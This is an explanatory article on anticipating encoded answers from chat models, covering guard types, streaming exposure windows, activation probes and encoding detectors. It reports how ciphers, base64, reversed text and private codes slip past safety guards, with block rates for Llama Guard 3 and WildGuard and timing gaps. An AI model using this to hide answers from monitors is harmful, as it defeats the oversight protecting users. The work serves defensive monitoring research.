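# Using the conversation to anticipate encoded answers from a language model before they are complete

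## What does it mean to anticipate an encoded answer?

Anticipating an encoded answer means working out, before a language model's reply is complete, that it will be in a cipher, reversed text, an invented language or some other form that is not ordinary readable prose, based on what the person has asked. The idea comes from the safety engineering of chat systems. A company that offers a language model to the public often runs a second program beside it, called a guard, which labels text as safe or unsafe and can stop an answer. If a user asks for an answer in code, the guard may let through text that it would have stopped in English. The request for the code is usually readable in the conversation, and it can give a monitor information that the answer alone may not contain.

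### Tokens, streaming and the place of the guard

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word or a syllable. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the request and the tokens it has already written (the prefix), and picks one. In the usual notation, x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Chat products commonly stream answers, which means they display the prefix as it grows.

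There are three types of guard, which differ in what they read. An input classifier reads only the request, so it can act before the model starts writing, but it has to judge an answer that does not yet exist. An output-only classifier reads the answer without the request. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation before it. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes a guard that reads both sides during streaming, defines the task formally. At step t, the guard receives the input x, the earlier tokens, and the new token yₜ, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). Like any guard that works while the model is still writing, it cannot read later tokens.

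How often the guard runs is a separate choice, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SentGuard* as a schedule of calls. For an answer of T tokens, a guard that checks every token makes T calls, most of them on fragments. A guard that waits for the whole answer makes one call with all the context, but by then it can't block anything the user has already read. Their system runs at the end of each sentence.

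### One sentence in five forms

The table shows a harmless sentence in plain English and in four encodings.

| Form | The sentence | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | The soup is hot | English |
| Reversed | toh si puos ehT | The thought of reading backwards |
| Letter shift of three | Wkh vrxs lv krw | The size of the shift, or the patience to try all of them |
| Base64 | VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90 | A published table of 64 characters |
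| Invented vocabulary | Ka mivo len dastu | The word list on which the user and the model agreed |

The letter shift, which Julius Caesar used in his private correspondence, replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A reader who does not know the number can try all 25 shifts and keep the one that yields English. This method occasionally fails on very short texts, since a shift of nine turns "river" into "arena", but about six letters are almost always enough to identify the right shift.

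Base64 is easier, though it looks harder. An encoder splits the text's stored bits into groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters. Three letters become four characters, so "The" becomes "VGhl". Decoding it requires no secret key. Programmers use Base64 to embed images in web pages and attachments in email, and most software follows the specification in *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006).

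Such knowledge doesn't help with the last line of the table. A reader may guess that the four words stand for four English words, but can get no further. If the user had written earlier in the conversation that "ka" means "the", "mivo" means "soup", "len" means "is" and "dastu" means "hot", anyone could read the line at once.

### Public and private encodings

A reader can undo a public encoding from general knowledge, but needs the conversation to undo a private one, because the key appears only there. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found both kinds when they tested an earlier set of guards at the AI company Anthropic, guards that judged requests and answers separately. Testers had told models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocuous ones such as "food flavorings". The researchers found that some of the resulting answers cannot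 be interpreted without the request, whereas many other disguises, such as base64, can. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language summary of the same work, explains that advice on using food flavorings appears benign by itself, but is easier to recognise as harmful beside a request that sets up the phrase as code for reagents.

With base64, the guard can use the request to choose the right decoder, though it could also have identified the encoding from the text itself. With a private code, the request contains the key the guard needs to decode the answer.

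Some encodings fall between the two, such as a scrambled alphabet, in which every letter stands for another according to a table that the user made up. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible tables, so the table looks like a private key. But English is so repetitive that enough encoded text can reveal the table. Cryptographers estimate how much text is enough by dividing the uncertainty about the key by the redundancy of the language. The key has log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of uncertainty and each letter of English carries about 3.2 bits of redundancy, which gives 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters. Several tables yield sensible English for a shorter text, such as the 12 letters of "The soup is hot", but usually only one does for a longer text. For a guard that follows an answer from its first token, a scrambled alphabet is therefore a private encoding at first, but one that it could in principle break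 after a sentence or so.

An encoding that can be undone in principle may not be undone in practice. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn languages from examples, scrambled the alphabets of real languages, gave the results invented names and presented them to models as new languages. When tested, the models could not undo the scrambling, even with step-by-step instructions. Whether an encoding is public depends partly on who is reading and how much text there is.

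A private code also doesn't need to come with a list. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaces words with other ordinary words under a fixed, reversible mapping, so "school" might become "apple" wherever it occurs. The model has to infer the mapping from demonstrations in the conversation. Under such a scheme, the soup sentence could become "The garden is late". This looks like ordinary English, so a monitor that checks only for strange-looking text would miss it.

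### Requested form and observed form

The form of an answer is the language, script or encoding it is written in, as distinct from its content. A conversation can request a form explicitly ("answer in base64") or implicitly, as when a user who has exchanged several messages in a private code sends another. Otherwise, the requested form is ordinary prose in the user's language. The observed form is the form of the prefix, the part of the answer written so far. If both forms are classified as plain or encoded, there are four combinations.

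| | Plain text observed | Encoded text observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain text requested** | Ordinary conversation | Unexplained encoding |
| **Encoded text requested** | A refusal, a failure, or an answer not yet begun | Anticipated encoding |

If a user asks for "The soup is hot" in base64 and receives VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90, the encoding is anticipated. If the user asks in plain English how the soup is and receives the same string, the encoding is unexplained, because the conversation contains no visible request for it. The model may have a fault, or the monitor may not have recognised an instruction to encode the answer.

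Plain text in response to a request for an encoded answer is the hardest combination to interpret early on. The model may have declined, or it may have tried to write the cipher and lapsed into English. It may also have written only an introduction, such as "Of course, here is the sentence in base64:", which is a dozen tokens of plain prose before the encoded text begins. An exchange can move from one cell of the table to another while the answer streams, so a monitor that assigns a cell at the third token will often have to change it.

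A monitor that checks only for a mismatch between the requested form and the output's form can miss encoded answers that a user requested. Let r = 1 if the conversation requests encoded text and o = 1 if the prefix looks encoded, so that the alarm fires when r ≠ o. If a user asks for a cipher and gets one, both values are 1 and the alarm does not fire, even though an output-only classifier may be unable to read the answer.

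A joint signal is any rule that takes both r and o as inputs, so it is broader than a mismatch. Two yes-or-no inputs allow sixteen yes-or-no rules, and mismatch is one of them. Another is "fire when both are 1", which covers the delivered cipher but also flags every harmless puzzle and programming exercise that uses a cipher. A monitor might also use the pair to choose what to do next, such as decoding the prefix with the requested method, without raising an alarm.

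The yes-or-no version also ignores which encoding the user requested. If a user asks for reversed text and receives base64, r = 1 and o = 1, but the encoding is unexplained by the definition above because nobody asked for base64. A monitor that records the requested encoding would detect the mismatch.

### Encoded, readable, harmful

Whether a text is encoded, what it says and whether it is harmful are three separate questions. The soup sentence in base64 is encoded, easy to decode and harmless. To a reader without the word list, "Ka mivo len dastu" is evidently encoded, but its meaning and whether it is harmful are unknown. Dangerous instructions in plain English are harmful but not encoded.

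The distinction matters in practice because a failure at each point needs a different repair. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated reading from judging in two openly available guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They tested encoded requests rather than encoded answers, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, under 19 encoding conditions. They recorded each guard's verdict and also examined its internal activations with a probe, a small linear classifier trained to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain text. Where the probe could still tell harmful from harmless requests in encoded form without retraining, the guard's activations held usable information about the content.

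With text full of invisible zero-width characters, Zhang and colleagues found that one guard passed 8 in 100 prompts as safe, and the other 7 in 100, even though the harmful content could be read from the activations. More training on verdicts might fix that, but it would do little for a guard whose activations never represented the content. On genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100, but the probe had no usable signal there, so the researchers report those cases as unmeasured and don't conclude that the guards decoded nothing.

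They also looked for cases where a guard blocked encoded text without decoding it, which would suggest that it was reacting to the text's appearance. The rate was close to zero for all but two pairings of guard and encoding, and in those two the probe could not measure decoding. These tests therefore gave little evidence that the guards treat encoding itself as a warning. The study covers only two guards and one English data set, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the guard's verdict uses it. Still, the results are a good reason to use a separate obfuscation flag, which signals that the text so far looks encoded, rather than assume that a harm classifier will also detect encoding. It is also a mistake to treat blocking encoded text as evidence that a guard detects harm. A guard that blocked everything in an odd format would score perfectly on harmful ciphers, which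 is why Zhang and colleagues ran the harmless requests through the same encodings.

### Why timing matters

A product can't take back text that a user has already read. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for a product whose guard is designed to judge complete answers. The product can hold the answer back until the guard has finished, which delays the response, or show tokens before the verdict, which leaves an "exposure window".

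Commercial services offer both. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that buffers each chunk of an answer until the scan is complete, and a faster mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that in its faster mode offending content may appear briefly before the guard reacts. The chunks can be small, since AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters. Yu and colleagues reduce the delay by having their guard check one sentence while the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. The user sees only sentences that have passed.

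Encoding disrupts these arrangements in ways their designers may not have considered. A base64 string contains no full stops, so a guard that checks the text at the end of each sentence may not check it until the string ends. Fifty characters of base64 encode only about 37 characters of the message. If a model reverses a whole answer, it outputs the last words first.

Checking early also means judging from less text, even when that text is fully readable. Yu and colleagues ran guards on growing prefixes of answers and counted a false alarm if the guard flagged a safe answer at any point. On their own test set, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard designed for complete answers, wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers, though it did well on the same set when given whole answers. SentGuard, which they trained on prefixes, detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences across five test sets and wrongly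 flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

Kavumba and colleagues go further and train a guard to forecast. For a request x and a prefix, the target is the average harm score of the likely complete answers:

V(x, prefix) = average, over likely continuations, of harm(x, prefix + continuation)

They estimate it by having four models write four continuations each and scoring the sixteen results with an existing guard. The new guard they train on these scores can then raise its own score before any harmful words appear. However, if the continuations are in a cipher that the existing guard cannot read, the new guard learns very little from the scores. Forecasting only the form of the answer is a more modest task because it requires no decoding. When the user has written "answer in base64", a monitor can attempt this forecast before the first token.

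## What can be known before the first word of the answer?

Before the model writes anything, a monitor can use the text of the conversation and the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes that text. The conversation shows what the user has asked for. The activations may also indicate what the model will do next, which can differ from the request because the model may decline to write base64 or try and fail.

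### Three ways to ask for an encoded answer

The simplest request for an encoded answer is an open instruction, such as "Write 'The soup is hot' in base64". A filter that searches for the names of encodings would catch it, but would also flag "What is base64?", which calls for an ordinary English answer, and would miss "Write every word backwards", which names no encoding. Encoded text in the user's message is not a reliable sign either, since "What does VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90 mean?" calls for a plain answer. A classifier therefore has to identify what the user wants done, and to which text. Chat models make these distinctions when they answer such questions correctly, so a guard built on a language model should be able to learn them from labelled examples.

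A user may instead teach the model a code and then use it. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) gave examples of a letter-substitution cipher in the prompt and then asked a question in it. In the soup conversation, the word list might come in the first message and the question "Ka mivo len?" ("The soup is?") in the fifth. A classifier that reads only the fifth message will not see the list. Lists of word pairs have a recognisable layout, so a classifier could probably spot them. Worked examples without a list are harder to spot, especially under a scheme like that of *ICL CIPHERS*, where both the lesson and the coded question use ordinary words.

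The parts of an instruction can also be far apart in the conversation. Suppose a user opens with "When I say 'the usual way', I mean base64", chats about cooking for a while, and then writes "Now the soup sentence, the usual way". The first message only defines a phrase and the last sounds like a remark about cooking, so a guard that classifies each message separately has no basis for flagging the last one. A guard that reads the messages together can connect them if the definition is still within its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A monitor could also keep a list of every code or convention the user introduces and check each new request against it.

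All this assumes that the guard can read the request. A user who has been writing in a cipher can put the instruction in cipher too, so the guard has to decode the message before it can tell what form of answer the user wants.

### How two guards treat encoded requests

Zhang and colleagues tested two guards on encoded requests, the language models Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Their tests come closest to measuring how existing guards respond to such requests and to being told that a request is encoded. They used 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless counterparts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Of the 19 encodings, twelve were ciphers and character codes (such as base64, Morse code and letter shifts), two reversed the order of letters or words, and five changed the surface of the text, for instance with look-alike letters. Every encoded request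 appeared inside a short wrapper, a sentence stating that the request was encoded and naming the encoding.

A guard that blocks a wrapped message might be reacting to the announcement rather than the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore put unencoded requests inside the same wrapper and compared "harm gaps", the share of harmful requests blocked minus the share of harmless ones blocked. A guard that reacted mainly to the announcement would block wrapped harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, so its gap would shrink towards zero.

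For Llama Guard 3, the gap was 0.75 on bare plain text and 0.63 to 0.70 on wrapped plain text, depending on which of five encodings the wrapper named. For WildGuard, it was 0.54 on bare text and 0.36 to 0.55 on wrapped text. In nine of these ten comparisons, the 95% interval for the change included zero. The exception was WildGuard with the wrapper that named look-alike letters, where the gap fell by 0.18. Labeling a text as encoded seems to have a small effect on these guards, if any.

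The control also showed that WildGuard's blocks of harmful requests written with combining marks (accents and similar signs that attach to letters) are not evidence that it decoded the text. It blocked 25 of 100 such requests, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests in the same wrapper and 45 of 100 harmless requests with no wrapper, so it blocks many harmless requests whatever their form.

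WildGuard blocked no harmful requests written in the twelve ciphers and character codes. Llama Guard 3 blocked 2 in 100 for one letter shift and none for the other eleven. Both guards blocked far more when the words stayed whole. They blocked 65 and 73 in 100 with the words in reverse order, but none with the letters in reverse order. On full-width letters, the wide characters used in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 in 100 and WildGuard none. A guard's results on one encoding therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

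Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither guard clearly reacts to encoding itself, but the evidence is stronger for ciphers than for surface changes. The guards blocked so few ciphers that they can't often be blocking text because of how it looks. For surface changes, the conclusion depends on the probe, which has to show that the guard had decoded what it blocked. The researchers used a lenient threshold for "decoded" and a probe that had already seen the same requests in plain text. With a stricter threshold and unseen requests, the number blocked without decoding rose from at most 4 in 100 to between 7 and 26 in 100. They had not yet tested the lenient threshold on unseen requests, so the question is less settled for surface changes.

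The study uses encoded requests but includes no requests for encoded replies, so it provides only indirect evidence about encoded answers. Still, if naming an encoding barely changes a harm guard's verdict, a developer can't rely on that guard to detect requests for encoded answers and will probably need a classifier trained to do so.

### Predicting an answer from the model's activations

At each layer, a language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at the last token of the prompt can depend on the entire request. The model already computes the hidden states at this last token to produce the first token of its answer, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation.

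To train the probe, researchers run the model on thousands of prompts and save the hidden state h at the last prompt token. They let the model finish each answer y and apply a labelling rule g(y), such as "count the tokens" or "did the model refuse?". Then they fit a function that predicts the label from h alone. For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The test uses prompts that played no part in the training. Although the label comes from the finished answer, the trained probe needs only the prompt.

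In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six properties of answers. Two were numbers, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The other four were the animal the model would introduce into a story, the option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining itself, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether its stance on a factual claim would match the truth. They chose properties that the first token of the answer could not reveal. They tested eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four tuned to follow instructions and the four base models they were made from, using small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes.

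The probes beat guessing on all six properties. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for the story animal, which had four possible values, 20% for the five answer options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one data set and tested it on another for the same task, performance fell but stayed above the baseline, so the probes had learned more than patterns specific to one data set. Probes with more than 128 hidden units did no better than those with 128. In a separate comparison of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, predictions improved with model size within each family.

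They also asked models to estimate the length of their own answers. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length. Instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and both did far worse than the probes. Asking a model "Will you answer in code?" might work better, because form is easier to state than a token count, but this result is a reason to test the method before relying on it.

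A monitor that acts before the answer begins also needs a way to discard forecasts that are too weak to use. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) added this to their probes using conformal prediction, which sets a confidence threshold on held-out examples. They searched for the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions matched what the model went on to do. Below that threshold, the probe makes no prediction and the model writes its answer. Their main tests used a linear probe on the 18th of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

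In one experiment, the probes predicted whether the model would answer or abstain. They made confident predictions for 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and benign requests, 44% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and a little over 15% in another such set. More than 90% of the confident predictions were right on all three sets. In another experiment, the probes predicted whether the model would follow an instruction to reply in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a structured data format. JSON compliance was harder to predict, and the probes made confident predictions for more than 8% of prompts on two of three question sets and for none on the third. At least 84% of the confident JSON predictions were right, a little under the 90% target.

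The format experiment is the closest of these to predicting an encoded answer, since both concern whether the model will produce a form that the user requested. The results suggest that a monitor will often get no forecast and have to wait for the first tokens. Ashok and May also found that predictions were less accurate for longer answers. The guarantee behind conformal prediction holds only if new prompts resemble those used to set the threshold, and a user who invents a code may well write prompts unlike any of them.

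Researchers have measured answer length most carefully. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens an answer would contain, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven data sets. They compared each probe with a constant guess of the data set's median length. When the prompt fixed the length by asking the model to count down from a given number to zero, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 5.3 tokens on average, against 150.2 for the constant guess. On ordinary questions the gain was smaller, and the probes' errors were between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's errors. These figures cover only answers that ended on their own within 1,024 tokens. This restriction excluded more than 30% of Llama's answers on one data set of long reasoning.

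Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because chat systems usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and predicted the length of each answer from the median length of the other nine. These predictions were still off by 34.8 tokens on average. A request for an encoded answer can be uncertain in the same way if the model complies on some runs and declines on others.

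### How much of this is already in the text?

A probe could succeed by picking up facts visible in the prompt. To check this, Merzouk and colleagues built a second predictor for the school mathematics problems that used only the prompt's length and its words, with rare words given more weight. The constant guess was off by 58.7 tokens, the text predictor by 50.5 and the probe by 42.3. The text predictor thus achieved half of the probe's 16.4-token improvement over the constant guess, and the activations supplied the other half, which this simple reading of the words missed.

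The proportion varies with the task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. The probe scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 88.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for prompt length alone and 50% for guessing. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares its probes for the same kind of question with predictions based on word counts and word frequencies.

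Such baselines are weak, however, because word frequencies can miss an instruction that a full language model can follow. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with a language model fine-tuned to read the same text, and the two predicted correct answers about equally well. This single-author preprint studied one small family of models and used the first 48 tokens of reasoning as well as the prompt, so its result may not hold for forecasts made at the end of the prompt. Developers should still run the same comparison before concluding that a probe detects something the text doesn't reveal.

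The comparison matters especially for encoded answers, because the user usually has to say what form the answer should take. If a text classifier can find that instruction, the activations may add little about the requested form. They are more likely to help predict whether the model will comply, or detect a private code that the model has learned from examples and the guard has not.

Probes can also appear to detect harmful content that the model hasn't decoded. With an ordinary significance test, the probes used by Zhang and colleagues appeared to detect harmful content in 17 of the 19 encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. For a letter shift, the probe marked 77 of 100 harmful requests as decoded, although the guard's underlying language model couldn't decode the cipher at all. Harmful requests in the test set were longer on average, and encoding preserved the difference, so a probe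 could score well by measuring length. The probes could also match particular requests they had already been given in plain text. After the researchers controlled for these effects and required the probe to score higher than it did on undecodable text, usable signals remained for 3 encodings in one guard and 4 in the other.

### Ciphers learned outside the conversation

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on conversations that contain neither an instruction to encode nor a key. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A customer can use those examples to teach the model a cipher, then send it questions in that cipher. The probes read the fine-tuned model's activations while it is in use, although Zhang and colleagues describe the work as detecting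 encoded content in fine-tuning data.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some on harmless tasks and some on ciphers. They then trained one linear probe to label inputs as harmful or benign, using activations from many of these copies at the last token of layer 32. The probe's accuracy on seven ciphers ranged from 96.8% to 100%, although it had not been trained on three of them, including one from an unfamiliar family of ciphers. The accuracy of a frontier model told to look for hidden messages ranged from 45.8% to 100%, and OpenAI's moderation classifier detected almost no harmful inputs. A probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly to ciphers, but adding even one family of ciphers to its training improved it sharply.

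These accuracy figures don't show whether the probe detected harmful content, an encoded prompt or a coming encoded answer, because the three always occurred together. Youstra and colleagues left harmless use of the cipher-trained models out of their test, so every encoded prompt was harmful. A probe that detected only whether a prompt was encoded would have scored just as well on those prompts. The models had also learned to reply in the cipher, so the answer was encoded whenever the prompt was.

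### A probe for "the answer will be encoded"

No published probe appears to predict, from the end of the prompt, whether a model's answer will be encoded, though several studies come close. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) uses probes to find concepts in encoded reasoning while the model is writing it. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) tests whether training a model to hide a secret in its answers leaves a detectable pattern in its activations. Other researchers use probes to score how harmful an answer is as the model writes it.

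The nearest result on the form of a coming answer shows that probes can miss information about that form. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger sequence that makes a model answer in French. Probes trained at each layer to tell French from English confidently detected French at every layer on natural French text. On prompts with the trigger, they mostly detected almost no French in layers 17 to 26, and the probability of French returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer. The information that would produce French was present in the middle layers, possibly in a direction that the probes did not measure.

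A probe meant to detect an encoded answer before the model writes it could fail in the same way if its developer trained it only to tell encoded text from plain text. Its labels should come from the answers the model actually wrote. The soup sentence can illustrate the range of examples the probe would need.

| Conversation | Answer | Label | Mistake the example guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
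| "Write 'The soup is hot' in base64" | VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90 | Encoded | Missing an open request |
| The same request, which the model declines | An apology in English | Plain | Assuming that the model will comply |
| "What is base64?" | An explanation in English | Plain | Reacting to the name of an encoding |
| "What does VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90 mean?" | "The soup is hot" | Plain | Reacting to encoded input |
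| A word list, then "Ka mivo len?" | Ka mivo len dastu | Encoded | Recognising only well-known encodings |

Each kind of example should include both harmless and harmful content, so that the probe can't rely on harmfulness to tell the kinds apart. It would also help to label the encoding and the token where the encoded text begins, since an answer may open with a plain English sentence. Predicting the exact words is less promising. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tried to predict specific later tokens from hidden states and found signals for them only in particular tasks, not in general text.

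Because answers vary from run to run, a single answer is a noisy label. If a model encodes its answer on 7 of 10 runs, the best label is the proportion, 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. Dong and colleagues used only the answer produced by always choosing the most probable token, and they suggest averaging over repeated samples as an improvement.

The test should include encodings and phrasings that were absent from training. Merzouk and colleagues studied a related probe, which reads every position in an answer and predicts how much of the answer remains. When they trained it on the two counting tasks, it did not beat the constant guess on any of the 22 tests with ordinary questions. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 tests. A probe trained on thousands of copies of "Write this in base64" could similarly fail on other phrasings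 and encodings.

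## How soon can an unfinished answer be recognised as encoded?

A monitor can recognise many encodings soon after the encoded text starts, because ciphers break the statistical patterns of ordinary writing. The test that needs the least computation counts the characters in each token, and can flag encoded text within about ten tokens. Other tests measure how predictable the text is, which letters and symbols it uses, and which language it resembles. All of these tests need only the part of the answer written so far, but each misses some encodings and flags some ordinary text by mistake.

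### Characters per token

Most language models cut text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text. After many thousands of merges, most common words are single tokens, while rare words still break into familiar fragments. Course slides from San Diego State University show that GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "antidisestablishmentarianism" into six pieces averaging 4.7 characters, including "ablishment" and "arian". Encoded text contains few strings that were frequent in the sample, so its pieces are shorter. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on malicious software packages, gives an example in which "Hello World" takes two tokens and "_0x50e6" takes six.

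Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turned this side effect into a detector. They divide the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flag the text if the result falls below a threshold:

characters per token = characters / tokens

Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. With every letter shifted by three, the passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token.

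The soup sentence, which has 15 characters, works out as follows with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

| Form | Text | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The soup is hot | 4 | 3.75 |
| Words in reverse order | hot is soup The | 4 | 3.75 |
| Letter shift of three | Wkh vrxs lv krw | About 7 | About 2.1 |

The first two counts are exact because every word is a single token. The third is estimated from the rate in the shifted speech, but any count above five would put the sentence below the threshold. Reversing the word order barely changes the tokens, so this test cannot detect it.

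To set the thresholds, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public data sets, on subjects including science, ethical dilemmas and a video game. They encoded each prompt in five ways: binary, Base64, a letter shift of three, reversed letters, and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits ("4" for "a"). With the original prompts, this made about 120,000 texts. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated plain from encoded text.

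| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, plain against reversed letters | Accuracy, plain against all five encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Reversed letters were the hardest encoding for every tokenizer. The figures in the last column make the method look slightly better than it is, since encoded texts outnumber plain ones by five to one and a detector that flagged everything would score about 84%. Zychlinski and Kainan describe no separate test set, but a single threshold can hardly overfit 120,000 texts. The narrow range of plain text is a bigger limitation, because the plain texts are English prompts, which contain less code and fewer tables than a chat model's answers.

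They also plotted the share of texts flagged against length, and concluded that the method works from about three tokens. It works less well across scripts, because ordinary text overlapped with encoded English when Chinese and Arabic were included. To fix this, they added GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits a single Chinese character across several tokens. If the decoded tokens add up to more characters than the text contains, the text is in such a script and the threshold doesn't apply. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

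### From complete prompts to growing answers

Zychlinski and Kainan built their filter for prompts, which arrive complete. An answer arrives token by token, and its first three tokens may not be representative of the rest. "It is a" has seven characters in three tokens, or 2.33 per token, so a monitor that applied the GPT-4o threshold at the third token would flag plain English as encoded. Three tokens may be enough to judge a complete short prompt but are too few to judge an answer cut off mid-sentence.

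A plain introduction causes the opposite problem. Suppose an answer opens with 12 tokens of ordinary English and continues in a letter-shift cipher, both at the rates measured on the speech. An average over the whole prefix falls below 2.92 only after about 27 tokens of cipher, and after a 100-token introduction it would take more than 220. A sliding window avoids this delay by averaging only the most recent tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan use a five-token window to find encoded passages inside ordinary prompts. At the same rates, a window's average falls below the threshold when about 70% of its tokens are encoded, so a ten-token window crosses it at the seventh encoded token, however long the introduction was.

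A model sometimes spells out a word in several short tokens where the tokenizer would have used one, so it is safer to run the tokenizer again on the text than to count the tokens the model emits. The threshold for characters per token also depends on the tokenizer. The software developer Simon Willison found that the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used 1.46 times as many tokens as its predecessor's on one long text. After such a change, a text that had averaged 4.2 characters per token would average 2.9, so a developer who kept the old threshold could see a sudden rise in false alarms.

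### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The test flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold, measured either over the whole text or in windows.

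Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on prompts ending in 20 tokens of machine-generated gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of ordinary English requests. The whole-prompt version caught at least 99% of the gibberish prompts for each of five models, and the version with ten-token windows caught all of them. On harmless instructions, the whole-prompt version wrongly flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed version 8.9%, though it flagged 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to discard that many harmless prompts, but suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need a closer look.

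Gibberish and ciphers behave differently under this test. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, state that perplexity filters flag most ciphers but miss Morse code entirely. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible, since Morse has so few symbols that the next one is easy to guess. With a GPT-4 tokenizer, they found that Morse took 6.9 times as many tokens as the plain text and a letter shift took 2.48 times as many. When Zychlinski and Kainan computed perplexity with three small models, the scores for plain and encoded prompts overlapped. Also using the number of characters per token separated the two groups clearly.

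*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a perplexity filter may need no extra computation, because a model already computes token probabilities. This saving is unlikely to carry over to encoded answers, because the model writing the answer has the request in its context. If a user asks for Base64 and the model is good at producing it, each correct token is highly probable and the perplexity is low. The monitor therefore needs a second model that is given only the prefix. This model's predictions also adapt to the preceding text. A word such as "mivo" in an invented language is improbable when it first appears but much more predictable by its tenth use, so perplexity is most useful near the start.

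### Letter counts and character sets

Codebreakers used letter statistics long before there were language models. The index of coincidence, which *An artificial neural network approach to finding the key length* (2023) uses to study a classical cipher, is the probability that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same:

IC = Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where fᵢ is the number of times letter i occurs and N is the number of letters. If all 26 letters were equally common, the index would be about 0.038. *A Matrix-Based Polyalphabetic Algorithm for Information Encoding and Decoding Using Number Sequences* (2026) lists typical values of 0.0667 for a cipher that replaces each letter consistently and about 0.045 for one that cycles through several alphabets. The first value is also typical of plain English, because swapping one letter for another changes which letters are common but not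 how uneven the counts are. The index therefore misses a letter shift.

A chi-square test against English does better, since it compares each letter's count with the count expected in English:

χ² = Σ (fᵢ − Npᵢ)² / (Npᵢ)

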